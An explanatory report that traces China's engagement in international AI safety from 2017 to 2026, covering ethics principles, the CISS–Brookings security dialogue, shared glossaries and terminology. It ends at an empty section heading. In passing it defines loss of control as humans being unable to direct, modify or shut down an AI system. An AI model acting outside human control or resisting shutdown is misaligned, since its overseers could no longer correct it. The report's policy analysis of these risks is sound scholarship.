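# How Chinese Scientists and Institutions Came to Take Part in International AI Safety, 2017 to 2026

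## Who takes part, and what counts as safety engagement

International AI safety is the effort by scientists, companies and governments in different countries to understand and reduce the severe harms that advanced artificial intelligence could cause. Chinese participation in it grew between 2017 and 2026. In 2017 China's State Council (its cabinet) issued a national plan for AI. At first Chinese institutions mostly wrote ethics principles. By 2023 leading Chinese scientists were joining foreign colleagues in signing warnings about human extinction, and in 2026 the Chinese and US governments agreed to hold official talks on AI safety.

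Outsiders follow Chinese participation in AI safety closely because China is a major AI developer. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, called China the key competitor of the United States in advanced AI, and argued that the risks its developers recognise and the safeguards they build will affect people well beyond its borders. But it is hard to interpret a meeting or a signature without knowing who the Chinese participants are, how close they are to the state, and what they mean by "safety".

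### The harms in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and it assesses only risks that arise at the frontier. Its terms are the closest the field has to a shared vocabulary. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain started this series of reports, and China is among the countries that nominated experts to advise on it.

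Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI, for example through weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks or loss of control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) distinguishes it from more immediate problems such as privacy violations, bias and harmful content. Work on either is called AI safety. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study or test advanced AI for serious risks, and some of them work mainly on the more immediate problems.

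Loss of control is harder to define. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, in wording reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under a stricter definition from Bengio and colleagues, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". A system that its operators could not control for an afternoon might meet the first definition but fall well short of the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition either in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. A Chinese and an American scientist who sign the same statement about loss of control may therefore disagree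 about what qualifies.

In this report, safety engagement means contact between Chinese and foreign experts, companies or officials about catastrophic harms from AI. Ethics principles are a borderline case, because most of their content concerns fairness, privacy and similar issues. Dialogues on military AI are also borderline, because the main fear there is that the technology could push two armed forces into a war neither wants. This report includes both because several of the people who worked on them later took up catastrophic risk.

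### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track 2 talks include only private experts. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, uses these definitions. Chinese state media use them too. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) placed Track 1.5 between formal government diplomacy and purely nongovernmental exchange.

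The meeting behind that article is a typical Track 1.5 event. The International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and the Asia Society, an American non-profit, held it in Beijing in August 2026. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) reports that about 40 people came, among them Chinese central and local officials, scholars, and American business and policy figures. AI was one of several subjects. Officials attend such meetings in an unofficial capacity. Experts at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) explained that this lets officials go beyond their government's talking points and try out an idea before it enters the official policy process.

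Track 2 participants usually know their government's position but need not defend it. The best-known Chinese-American Track 2 dialogue on AI is between the Washington think tank Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in October 2019, according to Brookings (2025). R. David Edelman, an American participant, argued in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the format gives governments "total deniability" and lets them take up an idea or drop it. But nothing agreed at a Track 2 meeting is binding, and governments hear its ideas only if participants pass them on in confidential briefings, memos or newspaper articles.

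These labels describe Chinese participants less accurately than American ones. A Chinese professor at a Track 2 meeting may sit on a government advisory committee and work at a university whose president is a party official. Many American participants also have ties to government, as former officials who may return to office. The track number identifies the capacity in which people attend, but is a poor guide to their independence from the state. A Chinese expert's presence at a Track 2 meeting is some evidence that the authorities tolerate the subject, but much weaker evidence that they have adopted the expert's view of it.

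### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The everyday Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". This makes it hard to interpret senior party leaders when they call, as they have for years, to "ensure AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable". They could be asking engineers to prevent dangerous malfunctions, or demanding that no foreign power be able to interfere with China's AI or cut it off. Sheehan translates the word as "safe/secure" in such cases. He concluded from the context that the leaders had mainly meant national security and sovereign control over AI, with the technical safety of the systems a lesser concern.

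Chinese engineers also run into this problem. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a distinction from two Western researchers, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, gives the example of the British AI Safety Institute, which the British government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse. Both names are usually translated into Chinese the same way. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security in technical writing, while leaving the established names of laws and standards unchanged.

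Chinese regulators also use *anquan* for the control of political content, which matters for any claim that Chinese and foreign views are converging. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released in March 2025 require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 main risks. Breaches of "core socialist values" come first on the list. Some of the other risks match international practice, but a good *anquan* score under these rules is little indication of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

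Context sometimes makes the meaning clear. In July 2024 the party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in a passage that also covered disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan inferred that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public, because the same document dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section.

All this makes the start of Chinese "AI safety" work hard to date. Searching Chinese documents for *anquan* turns up material on cybersecurity and censorship unrelated to catastrophic risk, while searching English translations for "safety" misses texts that are about such risk. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) uses "security" in translating a text whose opening pages mention Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. In 2021 Gao Wen, one of China's most influential computer scientists,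 and several co-authors published a paper with "security risks" in its English title, though most Western researchers would classify its subject as safety. The paper was about an artificial general intelligence that improves itself far beyond human ability, and they expected catastrophe unless people took countermeasures.

The harm a text describes is the more reliable guide, but the starting date still depends on whether one looks at expert concern, policy or public statements. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese technical experts' concern about catastrophic risk to at least the late 2010s, and date its first significant appearance in policy to 2021. Sheehan writes that prominent scientists and policy advisers began speaking publicly about such risks around 2020.

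### Four kinds of participant

University scholars are the most visible group, and Tsinghua is their centre. Besides CISS, it houses the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which does policy research and organises international conferences. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) notes that the party exercises extensive control over the administration, staffing and research priorities of Chinese universities. The party also listens to academics, who tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Chinese business leaders, in Sheehan's account, are neither as eager nor as able as American executives to shape public debate. This is one reason foreigners who want to reach Chinese policymakers often start with professors.

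State-backed laboratories build and test AI models. The Beijing municipal government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which develops large models and hosts a prestigious annual conference. Shanghai AI Laboratory also gets most or all of its money from the state. Peng Cheng Laboratory, which Gao Wen directs, is state-backed too, but Elmgren and Guest judged it less suitable as an international partner because of its close links to the Chinese military.

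Institutes under ministries are closest to government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has evaluated AI products since 2018 and manages an industry alliance, which gives it influence over companies. The China Center for Information Industry Development, under the same ministry, has played a much smaller part in international AI discussions.

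The last group is companies and independent organisations. Zhipu AI, a start-up that develops large models, has sent representatives to international safety meetings. It is a commercial firm, but it must file its models with the internet regulator before releasing them to the public in China, and government bodies can influence businesses in many less formal ways. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and convenes Chinese and foreign experts, is not part of the state but cooperates with it. In March 2024, for instance, it joined CAICT in a public call for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks.

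The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It drew its members from universities, state-backed laboratories and ministry institutes.

### Five people

A handful of names recur in almost every channel.

- **Andrew Yao** is a computer scientist at Tsinghua and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in his field; he spent thirty years at American universities before returning in 2004.
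- **Xue Lan** leads I-AIIG, advises the State Council from outside government and chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance.
- **Fu Ying**, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads CISS and is honorary chair of I-AIIG.
- **Zeng Yi** is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, who told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) recounts.
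- **Zhang Ya-Qin**, a former president of the internet company Baidu, now works at Tsinghua and, like Yao, served as a senior adviser to Bengio and colleagues.

Four of the five are at one university, and Elmgren and Guest found that CISS and I-AIIG share many of their staff. Several dialogues that appear separate may therefore reflect the views of the same few people, so counting signatures and meetings could overstate how broadly opinion in China has changed. This overlap may also have helped the group's ideas spread, since the person who hears an argument abroad sometimes advises a ministry at home.

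### Four periods

The subjects and channels changed more than the people did, and relations between Washington and Beijing limited what each channel could achieve. Tariffs and technology controls soured those relations from 2018. By late 2023 the two presidents were willing to endorse a government dialogue on AI, and Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* expressed hope that Track 2 experts could contribute to it. Conditions were less favourable in 2025. Singer and colleagues pointed to an American administration more interested in AI's opportunities than in its dangers, and to hawkish attitudes in both countries, while Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) described American and British moves to treat AI safety primarily as a security issue. Official interest returned with the summit of May 2026, where the two governments agreed to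 new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, but Tsinghua CISS still described intense competition, expanding controls and insufficient mutual trust.

| Period | Main subject | Typical channel | US–China relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | Ethics principles; military uses of AI | Expert committees in China; Track 2 security dialogues | Worsening |
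| 2023–2024 | Catastrophic risk from frontier AI | Scientists' joint statements; international summits | Strained, with an opening for official AI talks |
| 2025 | China's representation in AI safety; safety alongside development | Representative bodies and their conferences | Tense, with little American interest in safety talks |
| 2026 | AI-enabled cyberattacks; misuse by non-state groups | Track 1 talks, with Track 2 experts in support | Official contact resumes; trust remains low |

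## Ethics principles and governance norms, 2017 to 2022

China's official work on AI ethics began as part of an industrial strategy. In July 2017 the State Council released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which aimed for Chinese AI to match the world's best by 2020 and lead the world by 2030, when the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. The plan also set deadlines for ethics and law, and much of what Chinese experts wrote over the next five years fits that timetable.

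### The 2017 plan

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists China's targets for governing AI. By 2020, China was to begin establishing ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". By 2025, it was to have a first system of AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI security. A more complete legal and ethical system was due by 2030.

A chapter near the end describes how the State Council meant to achieve this. It wanted research on civil and criminal liability, and a system for identifying who is accountable for what an AI product does. The first safety rules would cover self-driving cars and service robots, which were already close to everyday use. Designers would get a code of conduct, and regulators would supervise every stage from algorithm to finished application. The chapter also provides for testing platforms, early warning of security problems, and tougher action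 against data abuse and privacy violations.

Almost none of the dangers that the State Council, China's cabinet, listed in 2017 were catastrophic. They included changes in employment, loss of privacy and strain on international relations, and the State Council told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. In a sentence on global governance, it also promised to study common international problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". In Marxist usage, alienation occurs when something people have made becomes a power over them, so "robot alienation" could mean something close to loss of control. It could also mean the estrangement of people who live and work among robots. A single undefined phrase is weak evidence that the State Council feared losing control of machines.

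The plan's proposals for international cooperation are partly commercial. In the same passage, the plan proposes new international AI organisations and joint standards, and encourages Chinese firms to buy foreign companies and spread their technology along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Elsewhere in the plan, the State Council wanted AI to support military command, and to detect changes in "group cognition and psychology" early to keep society stable. Foreign readers had grounds to treat the plan as a bid for advantage, despite the promises in its ethics chapter.

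### From a Beijing institute to a national committee

In 2018, more than 30 academic and industry organisations wrote a white paper on AI standards. DigiChina translated its section on safety, ethics and privacy. Three documents followed within four weeks of each other in 2019.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May, although some accounts give 28 May. Zeng Yi led the drafting. The endorsers listed in the document include Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) reports that the internet companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part through that alliance. This was a looser commitment than signing individually.

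The text has 15 short principles on the research, use and governance of AI. Most would have suited any ethics code of the period, such as those on fairness, privacy, informed consent, and explainable and auditable systems. Two of the governance principles are more unusual. One calls for cooperation across regions and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race". The other encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

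BAAI presented the principles as an initiative, and they are not binding. Under one of them, governance should match AI's stage of development so as not to hinder its proper use. *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a commentary published by TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, concluded that the principles looked bland and unsurprising but moved the global discussion forward.

On 31 May an industry alliance co-founded by CAICT published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in developing and using AI, and gave members and the public until 30 June to comment. DigiChina described the pledge as relatively general and the alliance as "pseudo-official".

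The national principles followed on 17 June, written by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up early that year. From the start, the committee's job was to identify areas for international cooperation as well as to research policy recommendations. DigiChina listed its chair, Xue Lan, and six other members: four academics, including Zeng, and one person each from the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition company Megvii.

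The committee's eight principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusivity, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance", or adjusting the rules as the technology changes. Zeng was a main drafter of this text too, and it overlaps heavily with the Beijing one. But it replaces the references to AGI and superintelligence with a sentence about continuing to study potential risks from "increasingly advanced AI". It also drops the warning about an AI race and adds a condition that international dialogue must fully respect each country's own principles and practices. A ministry's committee probably had less freedom than a research institute to use speculative terms, and more reason to protect China's ability to regulate in its own way.

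The entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists the eight principles as enacted by the central government and also calls them "aspirational". Both descriptions are fair, since the committee had official standing but its text contains no penalties and names no body to enforce it.

Fu Ying led the development of another set of principles in 2019. Singer and colleagues note that these included the idea that AI should be *anquan* and controllable, which is close to the party leadership's own formula. Fu's centre, Tsinghua CISS, had no power to bind anyone. Its dialogue with Brookings was just beginning then; the centre now counts 14 rounds.

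In September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee issued its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which included an instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Singer and colleagues date catastrophic risk's entry into Chinese policy to 2021 on the basis of that one instruction. In 2019 the committee had treated controllability as a quality that developers should keep improving, whereas the 2021 norms said that humans must remain in control at all times. The committee was still an advisory body, and Chinese regulators used separate instruments to set binding rules for companies.

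The 2017 plan and the two main texts of 2019 compare as follows.

| | 2017 plan | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | National governance principles, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control** | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" development; solutions for emergencies | Better controllability, along with robustness and reliability | Better controllability; systems that people can audit, supervise and trace |
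| **Long-term or general AI** | Long-term effects on social ethics; "robot alienation" | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on future risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |
| **International cooperation** | Joint work on rules; new international AI organisations and standards | A global governance "ecosystem"; no "malicious AI race" | Dialogue towards a common framework, with respect for each country's practices |
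| **Enforcement** | Deadlines for laws; a supervision system; an office in the science ministry to implement the plan | Voluntary endorsement | No penalties; trials in pilot zones, announced later |

### How far the texts anticipated loss of control

The word "controllable" is a poor test because it is so common. The Beijing AI Principles mention it alongside maturity and robustness, and the national principles use it next to a sentence about resistance to tampering. A system that works as designed and is hard to hack could satisfy both.

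The Beijing principle on long-term planning is more clearly about loss of control, since it covers superintelligence, the case in which people have most often worried about it. The national committee's sentence on increasingly advanced AI is a weaker version of the same idea. Both 2019 texts treated the danger as a subject for research, and neither described how people might lose control or what a developer should do with a system that resisted correction. The 2021 instruction that AI be "always under human control" is the most direct of the three, but its wording is broad enough to cover delivery robots as well as superintelligence.

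People outside the committees were also discussing the idea. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang wrote a long essay on taking superintelligence seriously, and Jeffrey Ding devoted a whole issue of his translation newsletter, titled *The Bostrom of China?*, to it. The title compares Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book on superintelligence did much to start the Western debate. Ding was then a graduate student in Bostrom's institute at Oxford, so the essay directly reached some of the foreigners most interested in the question.

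Chinese experts disagreed about how urgent the long-term risks of AI were. At a forum in Beijing in July 2019, Zeng, who later signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, said that the world needed "a strategic design" to guide AI for the next 30 to 40 years. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, pointed out at the same meeting that even AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, could do only one thing. He thought discussion was valuable but warned against writing policies and norms too early. Fu Ying told another Beijing audience that November that superintelligent AI was still far off. The long-term clauses were probably easier for sceptics to endorse because they asked only for research.

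### Translations, comparisons and UNESCO

Foreign readers could read the national principles in English on the day of their release. DigiChina published a translation, and the committee released its own English version, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), through China Daily. DigiChina's translators wrote that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable", keeping both senses of *anquan*. The committee's version, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (2019) also posted, has only "safety" there. It also ties the principles to the UN's sustainable development goals, where DigiChina's translation refers to sustainable development in general. The official English version is therefore closer to the language of international organisations.

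In October 2019 the German data-protection journal *Datenschutz und Datensicherheit* printed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) in English. This is evidence that the principles circulated among specialists outside China, but it does not show that they changed any policy.

In her November 2019 speech, to a session that also included Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Fu Ying argued that Americans feared Chinese ambitions partly because poor translation had led them to misread the 2017 plan. She said China wanted to become one of the world's major AI innovation centres by 2030, and had never meant to be the only one. DigiChina's translation does use the phrase "the world's primary AI innovation center", which supports her point about the wording. But the plan also has China building a "first-mover advantage" and "occupying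 the commanding heights of AI technology", and a better translation of the first phrase would not have made those goals reassuring. Fu wanted China to issue proper translations with its major documents and to correct misunderstandings quickly. The English text of her own speech misdates the eight principles to July 2019, while the Chinese text correctly gives June.

AI was already a prominent subject at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2018, where Lora Saalman, an American specialist on Chinese security policy, spoke in three Chinese-language panels on AI. In EastWest Institute's *Dr. Saalman Speaks at 2018 World Peace Forum*, she observed that these discussions were not purely academic, since people of Fu's rank were chairing them.

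A year later, three weeks after the national principles came out, Fu moderated an AI session at the same forum. According to CISS, which organised it, Chinese scholars presented both new sets of principles to foreign experts, and 16 people took part in the panel discussions. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme at the engineering association IEEE, argued that people from many countries and professions should write technical standards together. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, talked about putting such standards into practice. The foreign guests also included specialists on military AI. One of them, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, insisted that people must keep control of military decisions. Participants therefore used "human control" in at least two senses, to mean restraint on weapons and restraint on AI in general.

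The Chinese speakers wanted to contribute ideas from their own culture. Luan Qun, from a policy institute under the industry ministry, said that China should start from its own cultural principles. Zeng spoke of sharing Chinese philosophy with the world and drew on the traditional idea of harmony. The same idea appears in the Beijing AI Principles, which express the hope that people and AI will live in "symbiosis".

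Zeng also saw Chinese principles as part of a worldwide set. When the principles came out, he told China Daily that about 40 countries and international organisations had published guidelines on AI, and that the world needed a collaborative mechanism to govern it. He wanted China to join that discussion so that everyone could compare experience and learn from the best practices. He acknowledged that all such documents share a weakness, because many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term social and economic effects of what they build. He thought the principles would not be put into practice without more education for developers and the public.

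The widest forum for this work was UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, whose member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future* (Zhu and Chen, 2022) credits China with an active part in shaping both the Recommendation and the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies. Zhu and Chen both worked at Tsinghua and offered this as evidence that China was "a responsible power", so their assessment is a friendly one. UNESCO suited Beijing because Singer and colleagues describe the UN system as China's traditionally preferred venue, and discussing ethics there did not depend on good relations with Washington.

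### Were the principles only words?

Critics could make a strong case that the principles of 2019 were for show. None of them carried a penalty. The State Council had ordered a first set of ethical norms by 2020, so the documents could have been written to meet that deadline. They were also written to avoid slowing the industry down.

Fu described plans for putting the eight principles into effect. The government would set up 20 pilot zones by 2023 to test the principles and collect feedback, AI research projects would have to follow them, and companies would write their own standards. These were still plans in November 2019, and it is uncertain whether pilot zones meant mainly to promote AI would also restrain it.

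Binding rules soon covered some of the subjects in the principles. Fu pointed to rules on children's personal information online, in force from October 2019, and to a draft section of the civil code that would require consent before anyone collected a person's data. The BAAI circle had called for more specific guidelines, and it followed up with *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a further set of Beijing principles that was also voluntary.

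China then began to regulate AI systems themselves. In 2021 it introduced a regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or products a user sees. The following year it began to regulate "deep synthesis", its term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, and required conspicuous labels on such material. China was thus binding its technology companies while many governments were still discussing principles. The labels match the expert committee's 2019 request that people should know when AI may affect them. It is unclear whether the committee's text influenced the regulators, since both could have been responding to the same public worries about deception and privacy.

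The regulators' main aim differed from the scientists'. Singer and colleagues conclude that Chinese policymakers saw risks in powerful future systems, but that their immediate priority seemed to be "content security", which meant keeping AI output from undermining the party's control of information. Labelling fake videos protects viewers from fraud and also helps the authorities police what circulates. In 2021 China had an enforceable regulation on algorithms, but its instruction to keep AI always under human control was not enforceable.

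The charge thus holds for loss of control but not for Chinese AI governance as a whole. In its 2017 plan, for example, the State Council aimed for China to be able to assess AI security by 2025, and the expert committee repeated the aim in 2019. When such assessments became compulsory for generative AI in 2023, they dealt primarily with politically sensitive content. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that the Chinese experts' international work on catastrophic risk had still not led to substantive domestic policy, particularly on rigorous safety evaluations of the country's most advanced models.

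## US–China security dialogues and the strain on scientific ties since 2018

While Chinese committees were writing ethics principles, a small group of Chinese and American security experts began meeting in private to discuss AI weapons. Between 2018 and 2022 the US government investigated scientists over their links to China and restricted what American firms could sell to Chinese AI companies, but the meetings continued. By 2026 their main subject had moved from weapons to loss of control over AI.

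### The dialogue between CISS and Brookings

The dialogue grew out of the World Peace Forum of July 2019, where Fu Ying moderated the session on AI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants, that people from Brookings asked Fu after the session whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. The first round took place in Beijing on 23 October. The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest paid for the project.

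These were Track 2 talks, but several of the people who led them had ties to their country's military or defense department. Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings, led the early rounds. Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor, headed the Chinese team in 2020. By the fifth round, in October 2021, CISS listed the Chinese project lead as Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. His American counterpart was Ryan Hass, a former White House official. Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy until 2023, later took over the American delegation.

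Few AI scientists took part in the talks. In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complained that most participants in Track 2 talks on AI were foreign-policy and military professionals, and that this could leave technical safety neglected. Sun Chenghao works at CISS, which was itself involved in the talks. One partial exception was Michael Sellitto of the American AI company Anthropic, who moderated a session at the eighth round, in Milan in September 2023 (CISS, 2023), though he was the company's head of geopolitics and security, not a researcher.

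### How the rounds work

The two teams kept everything confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020), in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, described the first three rounds. They had begun with four subjects:

- targets or places that AI weapons should never attack;
- human oversight, and how to keep the use of force proportionate;
- limits on the data used to train weapons, and on corrupting the other side's data;
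- the part the two countries should play in making international norms.

Small groups worked on these questions between meetings and exchanged their findings before the next round. In the early rounds, each side also circulated memos. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American or Chinese officers believe that their counterparts do not understand these failures and will deploy unsafe systems, they have a reason to cut corners on safety themselves. A memo showing that the other side does understand them weakens that reason.

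The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, started with simple hypothetical cases and later ran games in which Chinese and American experts played on the same team. She wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had suffered the accident. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between their proposals showed what each side feared most.

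The best-documented rounds show how the agenda changed.

| Round | Date and place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | October 2019, Beijing; February 2020, Munich; October 2020, online | Off-limits targets and data; human oversight; norms |
| 5 | October 2021, online | Definitions; five scenarios of escalation |
| 8 | September 2023, Milan | Definitions; drone swarms; large language models |
| 9 | February 2024, Munich | First six terms of a glossary |
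| 13 | November 2025, Dubai | Tiers of risk; loss of control; non-state groups; AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026, Munich | Loss of control; misuse by non-state groups; nuclear and biological security |

The fourteenth round is the latest known. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) still counted 14 rounds in June. CISS (2026) reported that more than 40 people attended the fourteenth, about twice as many as in 2021, and that the experts also discussed alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Around the end of June, Xiao Qian and R. David Edelman described the project together at a UN conference in Geneva. Hass told Brookings there that progress was "very jagged" and that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing.

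The hardest part to trace is how the results reached officials. Edelman, who has worked in government, said that officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and rely on outside experts for them. Kahl and Zhu were well placed to pass ideas on. But the participants have publicly described their aim of informing governments, not the briefings themselves, so outsiders can only compare what the teams published with what the governments later did.

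### What the participants claim, and what can be checked

In April 2024 Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings that the dialogue had helped to "narrow differences and puncture myths". They listed three shared understandings: AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate; these weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control; and humans, not AI, must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

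Allen had already reported the first two in 2020, so the nuclear point was the main addition in more than three years. The two 2020 essays also differ on what the teams had agreed. According to Fu, both sides wanted countries to prohibit decision-support systems "not cognizant of responsibility or risk", but Allen's list of agreed points contains no such ban. Fu also described a Chinese proposal, which Allen did not mention, to sort weapons into five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated.

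In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The participants' biggest claim is that this agreement endorsed a principle their talks had brought to light, and Kahl said the team was proud of it. The timing is consistent with the claim, since Hass and Kahl had published the principle seven months earlier. But the US government had already committed itself to human control of nuclear launches in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so the dialogue cannot explain why the United States agreed. It may have made China more willing to agree by showing Beijing that the subject was safe to discuss, but there is no public evidence of this from the Chinese government.

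The glossary is easier to check. The teams decided early on that they needed one. Xiao Qian was encouraged that the five recognised nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after about ten years of talks. The AI teams instead published two parallel glossaries, each written by one side's experts. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared in August 2024 and gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is the Chinese companion. Neither is official. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow in the terminology group, argued that the differences were useful in themselves. When the experts compared their definitions of "meaningful human control", for example, they learned how each side's security culture shaped its view of the risk.

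Some of the American definitions are broad. Loss of control is a context in which people cannot "direct or oversee" an AI system, so a failure of oversight alone would count. An event counts as an existential risk if it would do lasting harm to a fifth or more of humanity, or if it would at once make half or more of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Many people use "existential risk" to mean human extinction, and a Chinese reader who assumed that meaning would misunderstand an American using the glossary.

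The teams also worked on crisis communication. CISS (2020) reported that participants in the third round, in October 2020, generally agreed that the two countries should set up a mechanism for managing AI-related crises. Later proposals were more detailed. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson set out a model of how an AI failure could become a military crisis, and three other members of the dialogue responded. Kahl suggested standard procedures for the two militaries to contact each other when an AI-enabled platform does something unintended. He also wanted both governments to promise not to use AI to fake messages on official channels. Sun asked for technical checks that would help each side distinguish a malfunction from an attack. By November 2026, the two governments were working on an emergency channel for AI incidents, but no public evidence shows that they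 took the idea from this group.

### Why weapons came first

When Brookings was planning the dialogue in 2018, AlphaGo's victories had recently convinced many people that AI was advancing faster than expected, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole feared that each country would build up its military AI without knowing what the other intended, until they stumbled into a conflict neither wanted. He and his colleagues had in mind the example of nuclear arms control, in which the two superpowers worked out norms before other countries adopted them.

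The choice also suited the hosts, since CISS is a security centre led by a former diplomat and Brookings ran the project from its foreign-policy programme. They could build on existing international law, whereas no comparable rules covered an AI system that escaped human control. An accidental war would hurt both countries, so they had a reason to talk even though, in Edelman's words, they met in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

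Advanced AI seemed a more distant problem, especially to the Chinese participants. As late as January 2025, Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, and Xiao said that experts in China were fiercely divided. Dong said one reason for the caution was that Chinese start-ups had to make money quickly, while American investors could afford more speculative research.

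Agreements on military AI have been hard to reach. Schneider observed that the United States had published its policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for Chinese equivalents. Kahl noted that observers can hardly tell whether a drone uses AI, and that an inspection close enough to find out could expose military secrets. Lu saw a similar problem in talks on cyberspace, where countries accused each other of breaking norms that nobody could verify. He thought AI safety offered more common ground because it was more technical and no country wanted to lose control of its systems. His argument helps explain the shift in focus towards loss of control, although the spread of large language models after 2022 was probably the main cause.

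### Prosecutions, blacklists and chip controls

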